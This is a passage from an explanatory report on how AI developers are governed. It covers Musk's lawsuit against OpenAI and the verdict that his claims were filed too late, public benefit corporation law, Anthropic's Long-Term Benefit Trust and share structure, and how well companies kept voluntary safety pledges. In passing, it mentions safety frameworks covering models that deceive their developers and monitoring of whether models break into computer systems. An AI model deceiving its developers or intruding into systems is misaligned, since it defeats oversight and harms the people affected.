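The rest of her reasoning was more encouraging for Musk. If he had created a trust, she wrote, stopping a breach would be in the public interest, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause significant and irreparable harm. In support, she cited OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, including its line that OpenAI was not organized for anyone's private gain. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence (NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid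 in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025)).

The judge also decided that Musk could sue as a donor, at least for the time being. Under the older American rule, someone who sets up a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it. The newer *Restatement* of trust law lets that person sue, and she followed it because California courts had been moving the same way. OpenAI raised the objection again in October 2025, but the claim still went to trial. Her ruling should help other donors, but only if they can show that their gift created a trust, and other judges don't have to follow it.

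The judge dismissed the self-dealing claim that Musk and Zilis brought against OpenAI's directors under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. That section lists who may sue, much as section 5142 does, and Musk and Zilis did not qualify because they were no longer members of OpenAI.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to support Musk with a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had cited that control to reassure and recruit staff. The judge rejected the brief partly because it made factual assertions. That was reasonable, since people who want a court to believe their account of events normally have to testify and face cross-examination. The brief would also have done little to support Musk's hardest argument, that his donations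 depended on OpenAI's promise. If OpenAI told its staff that the nonprofit would stay in charge, that is good evidence only that it made the promise.

### The trial

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. The court's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) provided for nine jurors and gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases, and Microsoft eight. Shortly before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases and made the jury advisory (Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*). She could reject the jurors' view on liability and, if Musk won, would choose the remedies herself.

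Musk told the jurors that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Molo argued that the breach came in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion for valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. He also questioned Brockman about a private journal from OpenAI's early years, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

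OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped his funding when they refused, and tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers also cited the nonprofit's stake, now worth about $200 billion, as evidence that the charity had not been stolen. Microsoft said it had checked OpenAI carefully before investing and found no conditions attached to Musk's gifts.

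Musk made his own case harder when he testified that he had supported some kind of for-profit entity. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he objected to the for-profit arm overshadowing the mission and making its leaders rich. This is a reasonable position, and the emails from 2017 would have made it hard for him to take a stricter one. But under that position, OpenAI had not broken its promise simply by setting up a company in 2019, so the jurors would have had to decide when the company had become too dominant.

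The judge also excluded the attorneys general's conclusions. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with California and Delaware, but not that both states had let the restructuring go ahead. The judge noted that Musk's lawyers would have nobody from either office to cross-examine, and that California's memorandum disclaimed any effect on other cases.

Musk wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman's removal from the board, and a reversal of the for-profit structure. Unusually, he was suing the same nonprofit that would receive the money, mostly at the expense of investors and employees. The sum depended on an estimate by his damages expert, Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50–75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The judge allowed the estimate as evidence without endorsing it. Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted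 to announce that the jury had reached a verdict.

### How late was Musk?

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. For Musk's claims, the time started to run when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. The cutoff date for each defendant is found by counting back the length of the limitations period from the day he sued that defendant. If the time started to run before that date, his claim was too late.

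| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI defendants) | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI defendants) | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Much of what Musk complained about happened before all three dates. His direct donations ended in 2017, and he left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and made its first deal with Microsoft the same year. In September 2020 Musk tweeted that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. The second Microsoft deal, in 2021, was made before the August cutoff, and only the third, in 2023, came after the cutoffs.

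Musk therefore argued that the earlier deals had not seemed to be a problem but that the third was, in Molo's words, a "horse of a different color". The judge had twice refused to dismiss the case over timing, because what Musk knew and when was a question of fact for the jury.

His tweet was probably the most awkward piece of evidence. If it showed that he already had grounds to sue in September 2020, the three-year limit expired in September 2023, about 11 months before he sued OpenAI and 14 months before he sued Microsoft. Keeping his original lawsuit from February 2024 would not have solved the problem, even if it had included the same claim, because the cutoff would have been February 2021, several months after the tweet.

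OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that there had been no wrongdoing, and also that Musk should have noticed the alleged wrongdoing years earlier. These positions are compatible, because if creating a for-profit company and working with Microsoft was a betrayal, anyone could have seen it in 2019.

The jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims against the OpenAI defendants were filed too late. Under the verdict form, that meant jurors skipped the remaining questions, as Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. They never considered Microsoft's cutoff date, because Musk could not win his aiding and abetting claim against the company after losing on the breach.

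### What the court did not decide

The jury and the judge decided that Musk's two claims against OpenAI and its leaders were filed too late. They did not decide whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, whether the 2023 deal breached it, or whether Microsoft knew. They also left open OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", under which a plaintiff can lose because of his own misconduct. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

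The jurors also did not say which event should have alerted Musk. They may have thought it was the subsidiary, one of the Microsoft deals, or something he wrote himself. Other donors can therefore learn little from the verdict about when a charity's change of direction becomes obvious enough to start the limitations period.

Both sides claimed more than the jury decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. The jurors had rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged breach, but had not ruled on the breach itself. Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and insisted there was no doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). But deadlines for filing suit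 help protect people who make decisions before a claim is brought. Between 2019 and 2024, investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI and employees took jobs there in return for equity. Unwinding the structure would have hurt many people who had no part in the original promise.

The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from acting. They were not plaintiffs, and California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charity case, so he may have until 2029 to challenge the 2019 transfer to the subsidiary. The agreements both states made with OpenAI in October 2025 are a bigger obstacle than Musk's defeat.

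### Where the appeal stands

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Eight days later, his lawyers were still preparing the appeal and also getting ready for a possible second phase on antitrust, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed since then.

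Musk's appeal will be difficult to win. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the judge had described the timing as a factual issue, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could identify a legal error. He might argue, for example, that the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own three-year limit, whatever he knew about the earlier ones. If he won on that point, he would probably get a new trial, where he would still have to prove that his emails created a trust.

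The unfinished antitrust claims may also delay Musk's appeal, because a party in federal court can usually appeal only once the judge has resolved every claim or entered a separate final judgment on some of them. The antitrust claims do not look strong. After three weeks of testimony about rival laboratories, the judge remarked that there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry", MLex reported.

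### Why gradual change is hard to challenge

Limitation periods work best when the wrong happens on a particular day, as when a charity's treasurer empties its bank account. OpenAI instead changed over about eight years, and at each stage its leaders could say that the latest change served the same mission.

A donor who gives a charity the benefit of the doubt can lose the right to sue by waiting. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, that investors' profits were capped, and that the operating agreement put the mission first. A judge might well have thought that nothing had gone wrong yet. By 2023 Musk had a better case on the substance, but OpenAI could say that its direction had been clear for years.

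Musk's lawyers also had trouble fitting their best evidence to their timeline. Brockman's journal suggested that OpenAI's leaders had doubts about staying a nonprofit as early as 2017. In an entry quoted by Bloomberg Government, he wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". This supported Musk's story of a long deception, but to meet the deadline, he needed the decisive betrayal to have happened in 2023, or at least not to have been visible before then. He tried to use a former executive's social media posts from May 2024 to show why he had not found out sooner, but the judge excluded them, pointing out that he had already hired lawyers to investigate in 2023.

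Future donors can avoid some of this by putting conditions in writing and naming the events that would break them, such as the nonprofit losing its majority of the votes. A donor who is uneasy but does not yet want to sue can ask the charity for a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for suing while they talk. Campaigners without a right to sue depend on attorneys general, who face filing deadlines, so they have good reason to send in their evidence after the first worrying change, even if that change looks too small to win a case.

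### What campaigners learned from the trial

Musk's failed lawsuit made more of OpenAI's internal records public than the campaigners had obtained. Gonzalez Rogers ordered the lawyers to publish each day's exhibits by 3 p.m., and from 4 May the court streamed live audio of the trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026)). Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023 testified under oath.

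Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models is still the best public evidence of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. Other campaigners soon used evidence from the trial. EyesOnOpenAI cited text messages when it asked California to reopen its agreement with OpenAI. An attorney general can demand documents like these but does not have to publish them, and campaigners cannot demand them.

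But the trial was an unreliable way to get information. The lawyers chose evidence to win an argument between the founders, so the public learned a lot about who had wanted to be chief executive in 2017 and much less about how OpenAI makes safety decisions now. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn had expected Musk to settle, which might have kept much of the evidence private. The lawsuit also gave OpenAI an opportunity to subpoena small nonprofits, which burdened some campaigners who had not brought the case.

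### Did Musk's motives harm the cause?

Musk's rivalry with OpenAI affected the case, though it was not the legal reason he lost. In March 2025, the judge wrote that his bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim that a conversion would cause irreparable harm. A year later, she ruled that his competing company, xAI, was "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial incentives, which let OpenAI's lawyers question him about it in front of the jury. They could then argue that he delayed suing because he had not minded OpenAI's for-profit arm until he had a competitor of his own. The jurors did not have to accept this explanation to find that he sued too late.

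The damage to other people was probably greater. California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, partly because of the bid. OpenAI justified its subpoenas by suggesting that Musk might be funding its critics, who then had to spend time and money denying it. Anyone who made similar arguments about the charity risked looking like Musk's ally.

Local News Matters observed that Gonzalez Rogers's 2025 ruling separated Musk's motives from the broader public question of whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose. Musk asked for the money to go to the charity rather than to himself, although a court order taking up to $150 billion from OpenAI's business would have been very good for xAI.

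A donor with no competing company would have been a more sympathetic plaintiff and might have persuaded the attorney general to help. But if that donor had watched OpenAI change since 2019, the same filing deadlines would have applied, and few donors could have paid for two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft.

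## What binds a developer that was never a charity?

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled its business. They lack that leverage over Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, which all began as companies with shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), xAI used to be one, and Google and Meta are ordinary corporations. Under Delaware law, PBC status mostly permits directors to serve the public rather than binding them to do so.

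### What directors must do

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365 requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank these interests or specify how much weight each should get.

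The duty is easy to meet. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid any decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a PBC's safety staff advise delaying a new model by three months, which would cost $2 billion in sales. Directors who study the advice have probably met their duty whether they delay the model or release it anyway, since sensible people could make either choice.

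Directors also face little personal liability. Owning shares, even billions of dollars' worth, does not in itself give a director a conflict of interest. If a director without a conflict gets the balance wrong, the law does not treat it as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate says so. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a director who neglected the public benefit would usually owe no damages. A developer can adopt a stricter rule, as OpenAI had to do for safety and security.

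At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The statement must include facts and an assessment, but the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

### Who can sue?

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Under Section 365(b), a person's interest in the public benefit doesn't create a duty for directors to that person, so nobody can sue simply as one of the people meant to benefit. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue either, but an attorney general can sue for them. The PBC rules don't give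 the attorney general that role.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs in a private company to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies once the company is worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 shows how much difference this makes. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which would make the company worth about $1.5 trillion. A 2% stake is about 339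 million shares, worth $30 billion at that price. Before the listing, even a co-founder with about 240 million shares would not have had enough alone. Now plaintiffs need only about 22,500 shares, or one in every 750,000.

A hundred investors with $20,000 each could therefore bring a case together, and a well-funded campaign group could buy enough shares to qualify. To sue on the company's behalf, they would normally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision they were challenging. They would also have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or acted beyond all reason. According to Not for Private Gain, there were no known reported cases as of May 2025. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety could sue under the same section.

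### Google, Meta and the case for PBC status

The PBC rules do not apply to ordinary corporations. Google's and Meta's published AI principles are company policy, which management can rewrite without asking a court or the shareholders. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) pointed out that the words were not legally binding. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so its principles last as long as he supports them.

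An ordinary company can still put safety first in many decisions, because judges rarely second-guess directors who say that caution is good for the business in the long run. That argument is much harder to make when someone offers shareholders far more than the company is worth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing such a high price. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have considered the public's interests as well.

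The best argument for PBC status is that it protects directors who want to put the mission first from shareholders who would prefer profit, and an AI developer may well have to choose between the two. But it doesn't help anyone challenge directors who prefer profit themselves. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Earlier listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic and have never had to decide whether to release a dangerous technology.

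### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In its 2023 announcement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledged that public benefit corporation status allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so Anthropic created a shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

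Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, later a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. The trustees now choose their successors, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. In October 2026 the Trust's chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees need to recognise which directors could judge the risks, but they don't need to evaluate models themselves, because Anthropic's filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control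 Claude*).

Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board by 2027. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the company announced in April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors now held a majority. One of them resigned the following month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. The trustees had the right to a majority during those five months but didn't use it.

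The Trust probably can't sue over the balancing duty, since it holds a single share with no economic value. It can replace directors, but the public can't force the trustees to do so. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quoted an account co-written by John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the Trust. According to that account, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake.

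### What the share offering changed

The offering documents describe five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
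| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the co-founders can choose all three if most of them agree. Otherwise, their votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the co-founders' majority, which ends only when the jointly owned company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Anthropic told investors that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

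Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, but neither stake carries general voting rights. This should make it harder for either company to push Anthropic into a risky release through a shareholder vote. But both also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Zinner noted that suppliers have contractual rights beyond those that come with their shares.

On paper, the Trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's seats requires additional approval, so the Trust might be able to fill only three freely. The larger uncertainty is who can overrule the Trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required majorities would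 rise as the Trust gained power.

People who worry about AI safety saw the shareholders' power to remove the Trust as its main weakness, because shareholders might use that power just when the Trust tried to stop something profitable. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thought this power was the best part of the design. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic for taking billions of dollars from investors and then letting self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up.

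Fried and Reiter based their warning on Unilever's purchase of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided not to renew the brand's Israeli licence. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had been trying to prevent.

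Fried saw the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic's trustees would be more careful because they would not want investors to remove them. His argument deserves weight, but by his count only three companies have tried such an arrangement, and Anthropic's had not yet faced a real conflict.

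The offering also seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees could do so together. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the override now protects management more than investors. Employees may be a useful check on the founders, since some joined Anthropic because of its mission. But OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's might similarly side with management if the Trust tried to dismiss Amodei or delay an important model.

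Anthropic's registration statement included more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported that they covered both existential risks to humanity and the difficulty of replacing directors. Such warnings could help a cautious board, because investors who read them before buying shares can hardly claim that the mission surprised them. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

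### xAI and how long the status lasts

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated aim was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI had to get an outside assessment of its public impact every year and publish a report.

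xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The company did not announce the change. It became widely known the following year, when CNBC found it in state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The people who were supposed to benefit had no say. A charity could not have done this so easily, since its existing assets would have remained tied to their purpose.

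Delaware used to have special rules for such changes. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of the state's code from that year, lists a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers and on appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders sell their shares at a price set by a court. The current code has no such section. A PBC can now drop its status the way it makes most other changes to its certificate, with the approval of its board and a majority of shareholders' votes, unless the certificate requires more.

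At Anthropic, the founders could supply that majority themselves. They would still need the board's approval, and the Trust chooses four of the seven directors, so the Trust would be the main obstacle unless the founders and employees had already overruled it.

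## Have developers kept their voluntary pledges, and do appeals to them work?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have no charitable purpose for an attorney general to enforce, so campaigners usually have to rely on these companies' voluntary commitments. Developers have kept them unevenly, doing best with promises to publish a document, partly because everyone can see when it is missing. When campaigners or legislators have complained about a broken pledge, the company has sometimes published an overdue report or reworded the promise. In the best-known disputes, no appeal has made a company return to a burdensome promise it had openly given up.

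### Three sets of promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to let staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming). They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) and to publish a report on every significant new model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

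The original text covers only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company slightly behind its rivals could release one model after another without ever having to report on them. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, which makes reporting much harder to avoid. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so a change of president did not end them, even though the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not survive.

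Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organised by South Korea and the UK. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

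That is a remarkable pledge for a company to sign, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Companies may also let their approaches "evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly.

Four AI developers pledged to let the UK's AI safety institute examine new models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had not given it that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

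In September 2026, President Trump signed a shorter White House accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its "four layers of controls and audits". Each company must monitor what its models can do, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports.

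Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) wrote in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

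The original accord had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company "will aim to" have held a meeting of its board committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date before its auditor has examined anything.

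Developers have continued to sign new pledges. The day after the White House set those dates, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check of the 2023 commitments is an academic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had satisfied each indicator. They used only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every company independently,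 and the whole team settled disagreements.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed only months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The results also varied a great deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Helping people identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
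| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest figure is a little too high because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The lowest figure, for model security, is either 17%, as in the study's summary, or 23%, as in its results section, apparently because Palantir received no points in one and full marks in the other. Either way, about 11 of the companies had published nothing about how they protect their models.

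Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for non-members. The forum can't be credited with the whole difference, because its members were mostly the largest developers, which had the most to report and the most people to write the reports.

### What public evidence can show

A score of zero on one of these indicators means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it without saying so. Companies have a reasonable motive for saying little about security, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reports.

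Earning a point does not prove good conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to reward constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with those steps. They had little choice because the White House never specified what "protecting children" or "empowering trust and safety teams" required. Even with detailed criteria, the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 decisions.

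The study also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. Measuring the effect of signing would require knowing what the companies were doing before July 2023, or comparing them with similar companies that had not signed.

Scores go out of date quickly too. Google earned six of the seven points for public reporting, including the one for publishing safety evaluations. But less than three months after the study's cutoff, it released its most capable model without a report.

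Promises to publish are much easier to check against public evidence than other promises, because a missing document is itself the breach. This applies to at least some parts of the Seoul commitments. On 19 February 2025, just after the deadline for safety frameworks, The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog, announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitments. It gave some credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose policies covered serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

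The evaluation organisation METR keeps a simpler list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it included 12 companies, ten of which were among the original 16 Seoul signatories. The six missing signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Meta and xAI were on the list, so a company could fall short in the Midas tracker despite having published a framework. METR's list shows only which companies have published frameworks, while the Midas grades also judge their quality. Neither can establish whether a company would stop work on a dangerous model.

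Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them, and include a way for the public to check them. The 2026 accord improves on its predecessors in one respect, because an auditor inside the company can examine things that no outsider can score. But the auditor reports to the company's own directors, and the public may never see the findings.

### OpenAI's 20%

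In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. Compute, or computing power, limits how many experiments researchers can run.

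Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

In July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that it would, but he said the company had always intended the 20% to cover safety efforts across OpenAI, not just one team. Altman repeated this on X.

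Kwon's account is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which promised the compute to superalignment and described that work as additional to OpenAI's existing safety efforts. Under Kwon's version, OpenAI could count tests and filters that it needed for its products anyway. The new promise is also larger, because Kwon wrote of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, while the announcement covered only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. That amount became a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

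Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has kept either version of its compute pledge. The original did not specify how the compute would be spread over four years, so the company could always say that most of it was still to come. By the time the senators asked about the pledge, the team it was made to no longer existed. The senators got a public reply within about ten days, which is more than most campaigners get, but it contained no figures.

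### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most intelligent model. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. When journalists asked why, Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish one when the model became generally available.

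Google committed in 2023 to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The commitment has no exception for experiments, and a model that anyone with a subscription can use is hard to describe as unreleased. But it does not require the report to come out on the same day as the model, so Google could argue that it was late by other people's standards without breaking its own promise. The Seoul commitments also require public transparency without setting a timetable for each model.

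Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Several AI governance experts thought it far too thin. A fuller technical report came out in June, when Google made the model generally available.

At the end of August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME first reported it. The signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose which governments and outside groups had tested each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

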